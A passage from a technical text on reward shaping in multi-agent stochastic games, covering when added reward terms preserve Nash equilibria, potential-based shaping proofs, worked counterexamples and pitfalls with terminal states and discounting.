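An original reward of zero would also prove the point, as it did for one-shot games, but the added term would then only break ties. With an original reward of $-F_i/2$, the added term reverses strict preferences. Lu and colleagues likewise use a game in which the added term reverses a choice for their result on potential-based shaping. The argument also covers correlated and coarse correlated equilibria if the mediator draws a whole policy for each agent before play begins, because the total then depends only on the policies drawn for the others.

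For Markov policies there is an equivalent test that looks one step ahead. For each $\pi_{-i}$ there must be a function $c$ of the state such that, whichever action agent $i$ takes,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_i(s,a,s') + \gamma\,c(s')\big] = c(s),$$

where the expectation is over the others' actions and the next state. The number $c(s)$ is then the expected total from state $s$. In the cleaning example no such function exists: cleaning leads to a total of $2.7w$ and not cleaning leads to zero. Potential-based shaping passes the test with $c(s) = -\Phi(s)$, whatever the others do.

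More reward terms are neutral when the transition probabilities are fixed. Suppose that a step always leads to one of two equally likely states, whatever the agents do, and that the designer adds 1 to agent $i$'s reward for reaching one of them and subtracts 1 for reaching the other. The expected addition is zero for every joint action, so no agent can gain from it by changing its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies changes of this kind for a single agent. But if agent $i$ could make the rewarded state more likely, the same term would give it a reason to do so. Lu and colleagues' converse lets the transition probabilities vary as well as the rewards, so terms that are neutral only for particular probabilities are excluded from the guarantee.

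### A case where others-only terms are safe

The general condition holds if agent $i$ cannot influence anything that the added term depends on. Three assumptions together ensure this:

- The term may depend on the state and on the other agents' actions, but not on agent $i$'s own action.
- Agent $i$'s actions do not influence the transition odds.
- The other agents do not react to agent $i$'s past actions.

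The sequence of states and the others' actions then has the same distribution under every policy of agent $i$, so the term's expected total is also the same. If the added term is $w\,r_2$, the absence of immediate effects establishes only the first assumption.

*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) calls a stochastic game "no-control" if no player's actions affect the transitions. Its example is a space probe whose scientific instruments are agents, each choosing which data to gather. The probe's position determines which tasks are worth doing, and its trajectory is fixed in advance. A designer could add a share of the camera's reward to the spectrometer's without changing the Markov equilibria, as long as the spectrometer's choices never interfere with the camera's data. If the two instruments competed for power, the camera's reward would depend on the spectrometer's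 action, so the added share would no longer be an others-only term.

The second assumption concerns only the agent whose reward changes. In the cleaning example, only agent 1 controls the state. Giving agent 2 any share of agent 1's reward leaves the equilibria unchanged, because agent 2 can neither clean nor cause agent 1 to clean. But giving agent 1 the same share of agent 2's reward changes agent 1's behaviour.

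A term that leaves out the state can still change how agent 1 acts. Suppose agent 2 can work or rest, and the designer adds an others-only term that pays agent 1 a bonus of $b$ whenever agent 2 works. If agent 2's policy is to work only when the workspace is clean, agent 1 can get the bonus by cleaning, and it will do so once $0.9b$ exceeds 1. Agent 1's action affects the bonus through agent 2's policy, even though the term includes neither the workspace nor agent 1's action.

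The third assumption holds when agents use Markov policies and agent $i$ cannot influence the state, because the other agents then act only on the state, which does not depend on what agent $i$ did. It can fail when agents have memory. For example, suppose a ferry passenger receives a share of the ferry's reward. If the captain cancels tomorrow's sailing when the passenger arrives late today, the passenger has a reason to be punctual.

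### Preserving the ranking in one game

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a non-neutral term can still be too weak to change the equilibria of a particular game. In the cleaning example, setting $w = 0.2$ adds only 0.54 to agent 1's incentive to clean, so agent 1 still leaves the workspace dirty.

Skalse and colleagues describe every reward change that preserves the optimal policies of a single agent in a fixed environment. Exactly the same actions must be optimal in each state, but the amount by which the other actions fall short may change. This condition allows far more reward changes than neutrality does, but the designer must first know which actions are optimal under the original reward. In a game, those actions depend on the other agents' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, so a designer who wants to preserve all best responses must check the condition for every $\pi_{-i}$.

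Checks of particular games are usually less complete. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, ten self-driving cars choose between two routes while twelve human drivers keep their habits. The authors tested all 1,024 combinations of the cars' choices and found a single equilibrium, with every car on the shorter route. It remained the only equilibrium when they raised the weight on the cars' effect on others from 0 to 100. This result is easy to get because the network was designed so that the shorter route is best for each car and for traffic as a whole. The accompanying proof assumes either that a switch that lengthens a car's own journey also lengthens the others' journeys, or that the weight stays below a maximum. The result therefore applies only to this network, and it doesn't rule out changes in mixed equilibria because the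 test covers only cases where each car picks one route with certainty.

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) adds a bonus for mutual cooperation to a game about the use of household appliances. The pure equilibria stay the same, but the probabilities in the mixed equilibria shift as the bonus grows. Checking only the pure equilibria would miss this effect.

A designer may also want to keep one equilibrium and weaken others. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a reward that penalises behaviour that depends on the previous round. If all agents play a one-round Nash equilibrium and ignore the past, the penalty is zero, and the paper proves that this behaviour remains stable under the new reward. The proof does not show that equilibria relying on retaliation, which the penalty is meant to discourage, also remain stable.

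### Why the order of trajectories is not enough

Abboud and Gal's guarantee for their method, ARMS, also concerns a particular original reward, and it fails when the other agents randomise. The proof adds the other agents' histories to the state, so that agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and then applies an earlier theorem about deterministic single-agent problems. But the problem is deterministic only if the other agents' policies are. The paper allows random policies, but its proof treats the others' fixed policies as if they determined a single action at each step.

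Randomising opponents can make every equilibrium disappear, even in a one-step game. The row agent can take a safe payment or guess what the column agent will choose, and the column agent earns 1 from a wrong guess:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Guess left** | 10, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Guess right** | 0, 1 | 10, 0 |

In every equilibrium, the row agent plays safe and the column agent chooses Left with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the column agent mixes evenly, for example, the row agent gets 5 on average from guessing and 6 from playing safe. The column agent cannot gain by changing its choice, since it earns nothing when the row agent plays safe.

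Changing the row agent's returns from 0, 6 and 10 to 0, 1 and 10 preserves their order and the row agent's best response to either definite choice by the column agent. But a sure 1 is worse than an even chance of 0 or 10. In the only equilibrium, the row agent now guesses left or right with equal probability and the column agent chooses at random, so the two games have no equilibrium in common. Measured by the original reward, the row agent's average return falls from 6 to 5.

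Skalse and colleagues identify which changes to a reward preserve an agent's preferences between all lotteries over trajectories. Apart from changes to transitions that can never happen, the new reward may differ from the original only by a positive scale factor and a potential-based term whose potential is the same in every starting state. Preserving only the order of trajectories allows much more distortion. ARMS trains its reward network on pairs of trajectory segments, with labels that show which segment earned more of the original reward but not how much more.

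The implementation departs from the theorem in other ways. The learned reward depends only on an agent's own local observation and action, and all agents share one reward network. The segments last 16 steps, but in some experiments the original reward arrives only every 20 or 30 steps, which leaves many segments with no reward from which to learn an order.

Abboud and Gal tested whether ARMS speeds up learning. Agents had to reach one goal after another on a 20-by-20 grid where obstacles filled 30 percent of the cells, and they earned 0.01 for each waypoint, delayed by 20 steps. Using two standard learning algorithms, Abboud and Gal compared ARMS against two baselines, one with no shaping and one with a potential-based term that used the distance to the goal. They ran each comparison ten times. Under one algorithm, agents trained with ARMS collected more of the original reward in groups of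 8, 16 and 32. Under the other, the advantage was clearest with 16 and 32 agents.

These gains do not show that the equilibria stayed the same, since the experiments did not compute any. The paper also reports a failure in which agents stepped back and forth to collect a small reward on every other move. The reward network then learned from these repetitive trajectories and reinforced them. More exploration reduced the problem. The original reward could also cause such a loop, so the failure is not evidence that the equilibrium set changed. It does mean that a theorem about the final reward gives limited assurance about a reward that changes during training.

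### How much damage a small change can do

When a term is not neutral, a designer can still bound its effect, as in one-shot games, but the bound now grows with the horizon. Suppose $|F_i(s,a,s')| \le f$ at every step for every agent. The discounted total of the added term is then at most

$$f + \gamma f + \gamma^2 f + \cdots = \frac{f}{1-\gamma}$$

in either direction. Take an equilibrium of the changed game and let one agent consider another policy. In the changed game, that policy brings no gain. Going back to the original rewards can raise the return of the new policy by at most $f/(1-\gamma)$ and lower the return of the old one by at most the same amount. So no agent can gain more than

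$$\frac{2f}{1-\gamma}$$

in the original game. Game theorists call a joint policy with this property an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain available to any agent from changing its policy alone.

With $f = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 2, which is 200 times the change in a single step. If the original rewards range from 0 to 1 in every step, returns can reach 100 and a loss of 2 may be tolerable. If the original reward is a single 1 at the end of a task, no agent could gain as much as 2, so the bound provides no protection.

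The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, an agent might choose at every step between A, with reward 0.02, and B, with reward 0. Lowering A's reward by 0.01 and raising B's by 0.01 makes them equal, so always choosing B is optimal in the changed game. In the original game, always choosing B loses 0.02 per step compared with A, which is a discounted total of exactly 2 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium also need not resemble any exact equilibrium, since the agent here always chooses B, while the original optimum is to always choose A.

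The designer often knows more about $F_i$ than its size. The proof uses only the difference between the added term's totals under two policies, so $\varepsilon$ can be the largest such difference. In the cleaning example, that difference is $2.7w$. Cleaning loses 1 in the original game, so agent 1 cannot clean in an equilibrium of the changed game while $2.7w$ is below 1, which recovers the exact threshold.

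### The cheapest change that installs an equilibrium

Some designers want to change the equilibrium rather than preserve it. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The designer chooses a target pair of policies and looks for the smallest change in rewards, by some measure, that makes this pair the *unique* equilibrium while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The designer may also require the value of the game, which is the first player's expected return at equilibrium, to fall in a given range. A benevolent designer might use this to make an unfair game fair, and an attacker might use it to steer the players.

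In one-shot games, Wu and colleagues show that a target pair of policies is the unique equilibrium exactly when each player is indifferent among the actions it uses, any unused action is strictly worse, and a matrix built from the payoffs of the used actions is invertible. Invertibility requires both players to use the same number of actions. For instance, if one player mixes two actions while the other always plays the same one, a designer cannot make that pair the unique equilibrium, because some other pair would also be an equilibrium. If the numbers match and the desired value lies strictly within the payoff limits, a suitable game always exists.

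The algorithm looks for an invertible matrix with low cost. It first drops the invertibility requirement and solves the remaining problem, which is a convex optimisation problem with linear constraints. It then randomly perturbs the solution within those constraints. The perturbed matrix is invertible with probability 1, and its cost is close to the minimum.

The size of the reward change needed to install an equilibrium has little to do with the size of a neutral change. In the choice between A and B, moving each payoff by slightly more than 0.01 makes B the unique optimum, but adding 1,000 to both payoffs in every step leaves the optimal choice the same. Wu and colleagues' method is for zero-sum games, where every change to one player's reward also changes the other's by the opposite amount, so it does not carry over directly to a designer who changes one agent's reward in a general-sum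 game.

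## Potential-based shaping in stochastic games

A designer who wants to reward progress at every step without changing the equilibria needs a term whose discounted total no agent can influence. Potential-based shaping is the standard way to build one. The designer attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, usually higher for states that seem closer to success, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

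to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

### The result for one agent

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this addition preserves the optimal policies of a single agent. They also proved that any other added reward for transitions may lead the agent to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to terms that were not potential-based.

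In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few positions in a line. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together give $2 - 1 = 1$, so the agent gets more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Shaping with a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next also subtracts 3 for every move back, so the two moves together give $-2$, as they did originally.

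The proof for one agent uses the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$. Since this amount does not depend on the action, shaping preserves the order of the actions in every state and the differences between their values. Klassen points out that the shift is the same for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

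### The proof for several agents

In a stochastic game, each agent $i$ can have its own potential $\Phi_i$. Take any infinite sequence of states and joint actions, and add up the first $H$ shaping rewards with their discounts:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi_i(s_{t+1})-\Phi_i(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H\Phi_i(s_H)-\Phi_i(s_0).$$

Everything in between cancels, because each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi_i(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it. If $\Phi_i$ never exceeds some bound $B$ in size and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^H\Phi_i(s_H)$ is at most $\gamma^H B$ and shrinks to zero as $H$ grows. Along every infinite trajectory, therefore,

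$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} - \Phi_i(s_0).$$

With finitely many states the potential is always bounded. (If play stops after finitely many steps, the last term need not vanish, and the designer has to set the potential of the final states to zero.)

The identity holds on every trajectory, so it also holds on average, however the agents and the environment randomise. Agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi_i(s)$ under every joint policy. Both sides of each Nash inequality fall by that amount, so agent $i$'s best responses stay the same, and by the best-response step so does the set of Nash equilibria.

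Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved the theorem this way in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. They do not state that the potential must be bounded, and they write as if each joint policy produced one fixed sequence of events, which is untrue when policies or transitions are random. This second gap is harmless, unlike the similar one in Abboud and Gal's proof for ARMS, because averaging over the possible sequences does not change a constant shift.

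### A three-state example

Two agents deliver boxes, one at a time. A box is at the depot, halfway, or at the shop. At the depot and halfway, each agent either pushes, for a reward of −1, or rests, for a reward of 0. If both push, the box moves to the next position. Otherwise, it stays at the depot or slides back there from halfway. At the shop, the agents have no choice to make. Each receives a reward of 10, and the next box starts at the depot. The discount factor is 0.9.

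This game has an equilibrium in which both agents always push and another in which both always rest. Now give each agent the potentials 0, 4 and 8 for the three states. The shaping reward is $0.9\times4-0=3.6$ for leaving the depot and $0.9\times8-4=3.2$ for reaching the shop. It is $-4$ when the box slides back, $-8$ when a new box starts, and zero when the box stays at the depot. Each agent's returns are:

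| State | Potential | Always push, original | Always push, shaped | Always rest, original | Always rest, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Depot** | 0 | 22.88 | 22.88 | 0 | 0 |
| **Halfway** | 4 | 26.53 | 22.53 | 0 | −4 |
| **Shop** | 8 | 30.59 | 22.59 | 10 | 2 |

Starting from the depot, the shaping rewards for one complete delivery add up to $3.6 + 0.9\times3.2 - 0.81\times8 = 0$.

When an agent is halfway and its partner always pushes, pushing is worth 26.53 in the original game. Resting once sends the box back to the depot and is worth $0.9\times22.88=20.59$. Shaping lowers both values by 4, to 22.53 and 16.59, so pushing is better by 5.94 in both games.

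The equilibrium in which nobody pushes also remains, even though the shaping reward rewards progress. An agent that pushes alone incurs a penalty of 1 and doesn't change where the box goes, so it gets the same shaping reward whether it pushes or rests. No potential can remove this equilibrium, however large the potential is at the shop.

### Two proofs from 2011

Lu and colleagues' article on the same theorem was under review when Devlin and Kudenko's appeared. Lu and colleagues prove it through action values instead of trajectories. They treat each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs are the agents' action values, meaning the expected returns when the agents play a given joint action now and their equilibrium policies afterwards. In an equilibrium of the stochastic game, the agents' choices in each state form a Nash equilibrium of that state's one-shot game. The proof then has two steps:

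1. Subtract $\Phi_i(s)$ from all of agent $i$'s payoffs in state $s$. This is an others-only term of the simplest kind, a constant, so the one-shot game keeps its equilibria.
2. Check that the reduced payoffs satisfy the recursive equation for action values with the reward $R_i+F_i$. They do, so they are the action values of the same policies in the shaped game.

To get from single states back to whole policies, the proof relies on the standard fact that, in a discounted problem, an agent that cannot gain by deviating for one step in any state also cannot gain by deviating for more steps.

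Lu and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state alone. The trajectory argument does not depend on the form of the policies, so it also covers agents with memory. Devlin and Kudenko prove only that potential-based shaping is sufficient, while Lu and colleagues also claim that it is necessary. Lu and colleagues also write a separate potential for each agent, which makes explicit that the potentials can differ. In the delivery game, one agent's potential could be highest at the shop and the other's at the depot, and the equilibria would still be the same.

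Lu and colleagues also discuss which potential to choose. If $\Phi_i(s)$ equals agent $i$'s equilibrium return from $s$, the value of each action reduces to its expected next reward, assuming that everyone follows that equilibrium afterwards. For example, if the potential is the "always push" column of the table and the partner pushes, pushing at the depot brings a net reward of 0 and resting brings $-2.29$. Halfway, the rewards are 0 and $-5.94$, so in both places an agent that looks one step ahead can see that it should push.

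This advice is harder to apply with several agents. A single agent has one set of optimal returns, but the delivery game has a different set for each equilibrium, so the designer must choose which equilibrium to describe. Even with the "always push" potential, resting is still the best reply to a partner that always rests. Lu and colleagues add that a designer usually doesn't know the equilibrium returns and has to approximate them.

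### The necessity game

Lu and colleagues' converse concerns shaping rewards $F_i(s,s')$ that depend only on the state an agent leaves and the state it enters. They prove it with a three-state game:

- In $s_1$, agent 1 chooses between going straight to $s_3$ and going through $s_2$.
- From $s_2$ the game always moves to $s_3$, where it stays.
- The other agents' actions have no effect on anything.

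Suppose $F_1(s_1,s_2)=1$ and every other shaping reward is zero. No potential can produce these rewards. The zero reward for staying in $s_3$ would require $\Phi_1(s_3)=0$. The zero rewards for entering $s_3$ from $s_1$ and $s_2$ would then require $\Phi_1(s_1)=\Phi_1(s_2)=0$. But then the reward for moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$ would be zero rather than 1.

The construction sets the original reward to 0.5 for going straight from $s_1$ to $s_3$ and to zero for everything else:

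| Agent 1's route | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight to $s_3$** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Through $s_2$** | 0 | 1 |

In the original game, agent 1 goes straight to $s_3$ in every equilibrium. In the changed game it always goes through $s_2$.

The general construction uses the difference between the discounted shaping rewards on the two routes,

$$\Delta = F_1(s_1,s_2)+\gamma F_1(s_2,s_3)-F_1(s_1,s_3),$$

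and pays half of it as the original reward for going straight. The original values are then $\Delta/2$ and 0, and shaping reverses their order. If the shaping reward is potential-based, both routes bring the same total and $\Delta$ is zero.

The construction requires $F_1(s_3,s_3)=0$, which Lu and colleagues do not state. For example, a constant bonus of 1 per step is potential-based, with $\Phi=-1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, and adds the same total on both routes. But the formula for $\Delta$ gives $\gamma$ instead of zero, because it omits the bonuses that agent 1 collects after reaching $s_3$, and agent 1 gets there one step sooner on the direct route. Including those bonuses in both totals repairs the argument.

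A shaping reward that is not potential-based can still leave the equilibria of some games unchanged. If going straight to $s_3$ had originally given a reward of 5 instead of 0.5, the same shaping reward would have changed the values from 5 and 0 to 5 and 1, and agent 1 would still have gone straight.

The counterexample is also a one-agent decision problem with added agents whose actions do nothing, so we can't learn anything about strategic interaction from it. Adding such agents turns any one-agent problem into a stochastic game. A guarantee that covers every stochastic game must therefore cover every one-agent problem, and so the converse for games follows from the converse that Ng and colleagues proved for one-agent problems.

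### Potentials that depend on the other agents' policies

For fixed transitions and Markov policies, the one-step test for a neutral term can be rewritten in terms of a potential. For every joint policy $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, there must be a function $\Psi$ of the state such that, in each state $s$ and for each action of agent $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_i(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)\big],$$

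where the expectation is over the others' actions and the next state. The potential $\Psi$ may be different for each $\pi_{-i}$.

To derive the equation, fix $\pi_{-i}$ and suppose that the term is neutral, so its expected total from state $s$ is the same for all of agent $i$'s policies. Call this total $-\Psi(s)$. If agent $i$ first takes any action $a_i$ and then follows any policy, the expected total is $\mathbb{E}[F_i(s,a,s')-\gamma\Psi(s')]$, which must equal $-\Psi(s)$. Rearranging gives the equation. Conversely, if the equation holds, the expected additions cancel from one step to the next, as in the telescoping proof, and their total is $-\Psi(s)$ whatever agent $i$ does.

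Some reward terms are potential-based shaping even though they don't look like it. Suppose two agents without memory play the prisoner's dilemma forever with $\gamma=0.9$, and the designer gives the row agent an extra reward of 1 whenever the column agent cooperates. If the column agent cooperates with probability $q$, the expected extra reward is $q$ per round. The potential is $\Psi=-10q$, since $0.9\times(-10q)+10q=q$. In the space-probe example, where the spectrometer receives a share $w$ of the camera's reward and cannot interfere with the camera, $\Psi(s)$ is $-w$ times the camera's expected return from $s$. Both potentials change when the other agent changes its policy, so no single function $\Phi(s)$ works for all of that agent's policies.

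For a given $\pi_{-i}$, a designer can test the condition by solving linear equations, with one unknown for each state and one equation for each pair of a state and an action of agent $i$. But the test must succeed for every $\pi_{-i}$, and it requires the transition probabilities. Ordinary potential-based shaping has a practical advantage over the wider class of neutral terms because it needs neither the test nor the transition probabilities, since the equation holds with $\Psi=\Phi_i$ even before averaging.

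### What the constant shift preserves

The Nash theorem uses only a small part of the telescoping identity. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observes that shaping preserves every property that depends only on the differences between expected returns, or on their order. Given a bounded potential and infinite discounted play, this includes the following:

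- **Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.** When an agent receives a recommendation in state $s$, its expected returns from obeying and from departing both fall by $\Phi_i(s)$. If it must decide before play begins, both fall by $\Phi_i(s_0)$.
- **Approximate equilibria.** If no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by departing, the same is true after shaping, with the same $\varepsilon$.
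- **Equilibria with memory.** The repeated dilemma has one state, so potential-based shaping can only add a constant to each round. With $\gamma=0.6$ and $\Phi=-5$ the constant is 2. The returns from cooperating and from defecting at once rise from 7.5 and 6.5 to 12.5 and 11.5, and the cooperative equilibrium survives.
- **Subgame perfection.** This is the requirement that the agents' policies form an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows them. It rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out. After any history that ends in state $s$, shaping lowers the return of every continuation by $\Phi_i(s)$, so a credible threat stays credible.
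- **Commitment.** Suppose one agent announces a policy and is bound by it, and the other agent then chooses its best response. The second agent's best responses are the same as before, and the first agent's return from every possible announcement shifts by the same constant, so the best announcement stays the same. An others-only term can fail here, because an agent that commits can influence what the other one does.

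The identity also implies that, from a given starting state, each agent ranks all joint policies in the same order as before, so the Pareto-optimal ones are the same. The sum of the agents' returns falls by the sum of their potentials at $s_0$ under every joint policy, so the joint policy with the highest total is also the same. In one-shot games, adding reward terms that depend only on the other agents' actions can change which outcomes are best, and can even make mutual defection the best outcome for both agents.

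### What it can change

The shift can differ between agents, so shaping can affect any rule that compares agents' returns. Suppose a game has one equilibrium in which agents 1 and 2 earn 5 and 4, and another in which they earn 3 and 6. A designer who wants the worst-off agent to earn as much as possible picks the first. If agent 1's potential in the starting state is $-4$ and agent 2's is zero, the shaped returns are 9 and 4 in the first equilibrium and 7 and 6 in the second, so the designer now picks the second. Rules based on each agent's gain over a fallback policy in the same game avoid this problem, because the fallback return shifts by the same amount.

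The shift can also differ between starting states. When both agents always push in the delivery game, starting at the shop gives the highest original return, but starting at the depot gives the highest shaped return. Someone using the shaped values to decide where the agents should start would therefore choose the wrong state.

Shaping can also stop two agents' rewards from being exact opposites. If $R_2=-R_1$ and the designer shapes only agent 1's reward, the two rewards sum to $F_1$ in each step instead of zero. The equilibria are still those of the original zero-sum game, but software written for zero-sum games may rely on the rewards summing to zero. Minimax Q-learning, for example, has an agent learn from its own reward and assume that the opponent's is the opposite. It still leads to the right policies, because the agent is in effect solving a zero-sum game with reward $R_1+F_1$, which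 has the same equilibria as the original. Devlin and Kudenko list this algorithm among those to which their proofs extend. A program that trains both agents with one shared value table would go wrong if it used both agents' rewards, because the table treats agent 2's return as the negative of agent 1's. Setting $\Phi_2=-\Phi_1$ avoids this problem by keeping the rewards opposite in every step.

### A recent use in simulated football

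Researchers still rely on the theorem, now with potentials computed by machine-learning models. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of eleven agents in a football simulator where the only original reward was for scoring a goal. They wanted the agents to win, but also to keep formation and pass as human players do. Their potential comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP compares an image of the current state of the match with a sentence such as "the blue team is passing". A second model uses replays to select a new sentence from a fixed list every 50 training epochs.

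Ma and colleagues set the potential of the final state to zero, as finite matches require, and prove again that the Nash equilibria stay the same. They do not discuss the theorem's assumption that the potential is bounded, but their potential satisfies it because the similarity score always lies between −1 and 1.

The change of sentence is less secure. Their proof assumes one fixed sentence, while the method uses several. Devlin showed that a potential may change over time if the shaping reward is

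$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent reaches $s$ and $s'$. The number that the designer subtracts when the agent leaves a state must be the same one that the designer added on arrival. If the sentence changes only between matches, every match satisfies this condition. Ma and colleagues' description of 50-epoch intervals suggests that it does, but their pseudocode places the update inside the loop over the steps of a match and calculates both potentials with the current sentence. If the sentence changed when the match was in state $s$ at step $t$, the total would include an extra $\gamma^t[\Phi_{\text{old}}(s)-\Phi_{\text{new}}(s)]$. The agents can influence which state they are in at that moment, so this remainder could affect their best responses.

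If the theorem's assumptions hold, using the sentences to reward pictures of good passing cannot make a passing style an equilibrium unless it already was one. It can only affect which policies the agents find. The theorem applies to any weight on the shaping reward, because changing the weight only rescales the potential. But in the harder version of the task, Ma and colleagues report a higher win rate with a weight of 0.5 than with 0.1 or 1.

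## Where the potential-based guarantee fails

The telescoping proof works because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. If the final step is missing or subtracts the wrong amount, a remainder is left. The equilibria can then change if an agent's choices affect that remainder.

### Episodes that end

If play stops after $N$ steps, the last potential in the sum does not vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped return of a finite trajectory as

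$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $U$ is the original return. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ is harmless because the starting state is fixed before anyone acts. But the agents' actions help determine where and when the episode ends, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ acts as a prize for ending in a state with a high potential.

In an example from Grześ, an agent can enter goal $g_1$ for a reward of 0 or goal $g_2$ for a reward of 100, and either move ends the episode. The potentials are 1,000 for $g_1$, 10 for $g_2$ and 0 for the state the agent leaves. The shaped rewards are therefore $1000\gamma$ for $g_1$ and $100+10\gamma$ for $g_2$, so the agent prefers $g_1$ once $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1. Discount factors in practice are nearly always higher.

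For several agents, Grześ uses a six-state coordination game that Craig Boutilier published in 1999:

- In $x_1$, agent 1 chooses between $a$, which leads to $x_2$, and $b$, which leads to $x_3$. Agent 2's action has no effect.
- In $x_2$, both agents choose $a$ or $b$. If they choose the same action, they reach $x_4$ and each earns 10. If they choose different actions, they reach $x_5$ and each loses 10.
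- From $x_3$, every joint action leads to $x_6$, where each agent earns 9.
- From $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, the game returns to $x_1$.

Suppose that play stops after two steps and $\gamma=1$. In two equilibria, agent 1 goes to $x_2$ and the agents coordinate there, either on $a$ or on $b$. The safe route through $x_3$ is also an equilibrium, but only if agent 2 would randomise in $x_2$. Otherwise agent 1 could go to $x_2$, match agent 2's action and earn 10. If both agents would randomise evenly in $x_2$, going there is worth 0 on average, so agent 1 prefers the safe route, which earns 9. No equilibrium always ends in $x_5$, because either agent could switch its action in $x_2$ and earn 10.

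Now let the potential be $M$ in $x_5$ and zero everywhere else. Miscoordination then has a shaped reward of $M-10$:

| Potential $M$ | Equilibria of the two-step game |
|---|---|
| **Below 18** | Coordinate on $a$; coordinate on $b$; take the safe route |
| **Between 18 and 20** | Coordinate on $a$; coordinate on $b$; go to $x_2$ and mix evenly |
| **Above 20** | Go to $x_2$ and choose different actions, in either arrangement; go to $x_2$ and mix evenly |

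If both agents mix evenly in $x_2$, their average shaped reward is $M/2$, which exceeds the safe route's 9 once $M$ is above 18. The safe route is then no longer an equilibrium, and a new equilibrium ends in $x_5$ half the time. Once $M$ is above 20, choosing different actions is worth more than coordinating, so the coordinated equilibria disappear too. With $M=30$, two agents who always choose different actions each get a shaped return of 20 and an original return of −10. Grześ states only that a sufficiently large $M$ creates an equilibrium at $x_5$, but the same potential also removes all the original equilibria.

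If the game continued, the step from $x_5$ back to $x_1$ would subtract $M$ again. The two-step version stops before that happens.

### Zero potential at the end

Grześ fixes the problem by setting the potential to zero in whichever state ends a trajectory. The last step then subtracts the potential of the previous state and adds nothing. A state that ends one trajectory can keep its usual potential in another that continues from it. The rule also applies to time limits, since any state can be the last when time runs out. Grześ notes that Lu and colleagues mention a condition on terminal states without justifying it, and Devlin and Kudenko do not consider one in their 2011 paper.

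Two simpler repairs are not enough. The first, which Grześ had earlier proposed, sets the shaping reward to zero for the final step. This leaves $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})-\Phi(s_0)$, which gives the agent a reason to favour particular second-to-last states. The second gives every final state the same potential $C$. This works without discounting, because the remainder is always $C$. With $\gamma<1$ the remainder is $\gamma^N C$, so a positive $C$ rewards agents for finishing early.

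The same problem affects the constant bonus per step, which is potential-based when play never ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that its potential breaks the rule at terminal states. Suppose an agent can either finish a task for a reward of 5 or wait for a reward of 0 per step, with $\gamma=0.9$. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, finishing immediately gives 6 and waiting forever gives a discounted total of 10, so the agent never finishes.

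Müller and Kudenko also require zero potential when a training episode stops at a time limit. This is correct if the agent's return ends there, but some learning programs cut an episode short for convenience and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. If the estimate comes from shaped rewards, it already includes $-\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the remainder. The final state should then keep its usual potential, because setting it to zero would create the bias the rule is meant to prevent.

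Shaping can also fail to guide exploration in programs that plan a few steps ahead. The R-max algorithm encourages exploration by planning as if every state it has not explored enough were a final state with the highest possible return. Grześ shows that shaping has no effect on where R-max explores if the designer sets the potential of these states to zero. A non-negative potential can direct the exploration while preserving the optimism that the algorithm's guarantees depend on. States that end the real task still need a potential of zero once the algorithm knows them.

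### The wrong discount factor

Designers sometimes use the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which looks like a natural measure of progress. If the agent discounts by $\gamma$, this difference equals

$$\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

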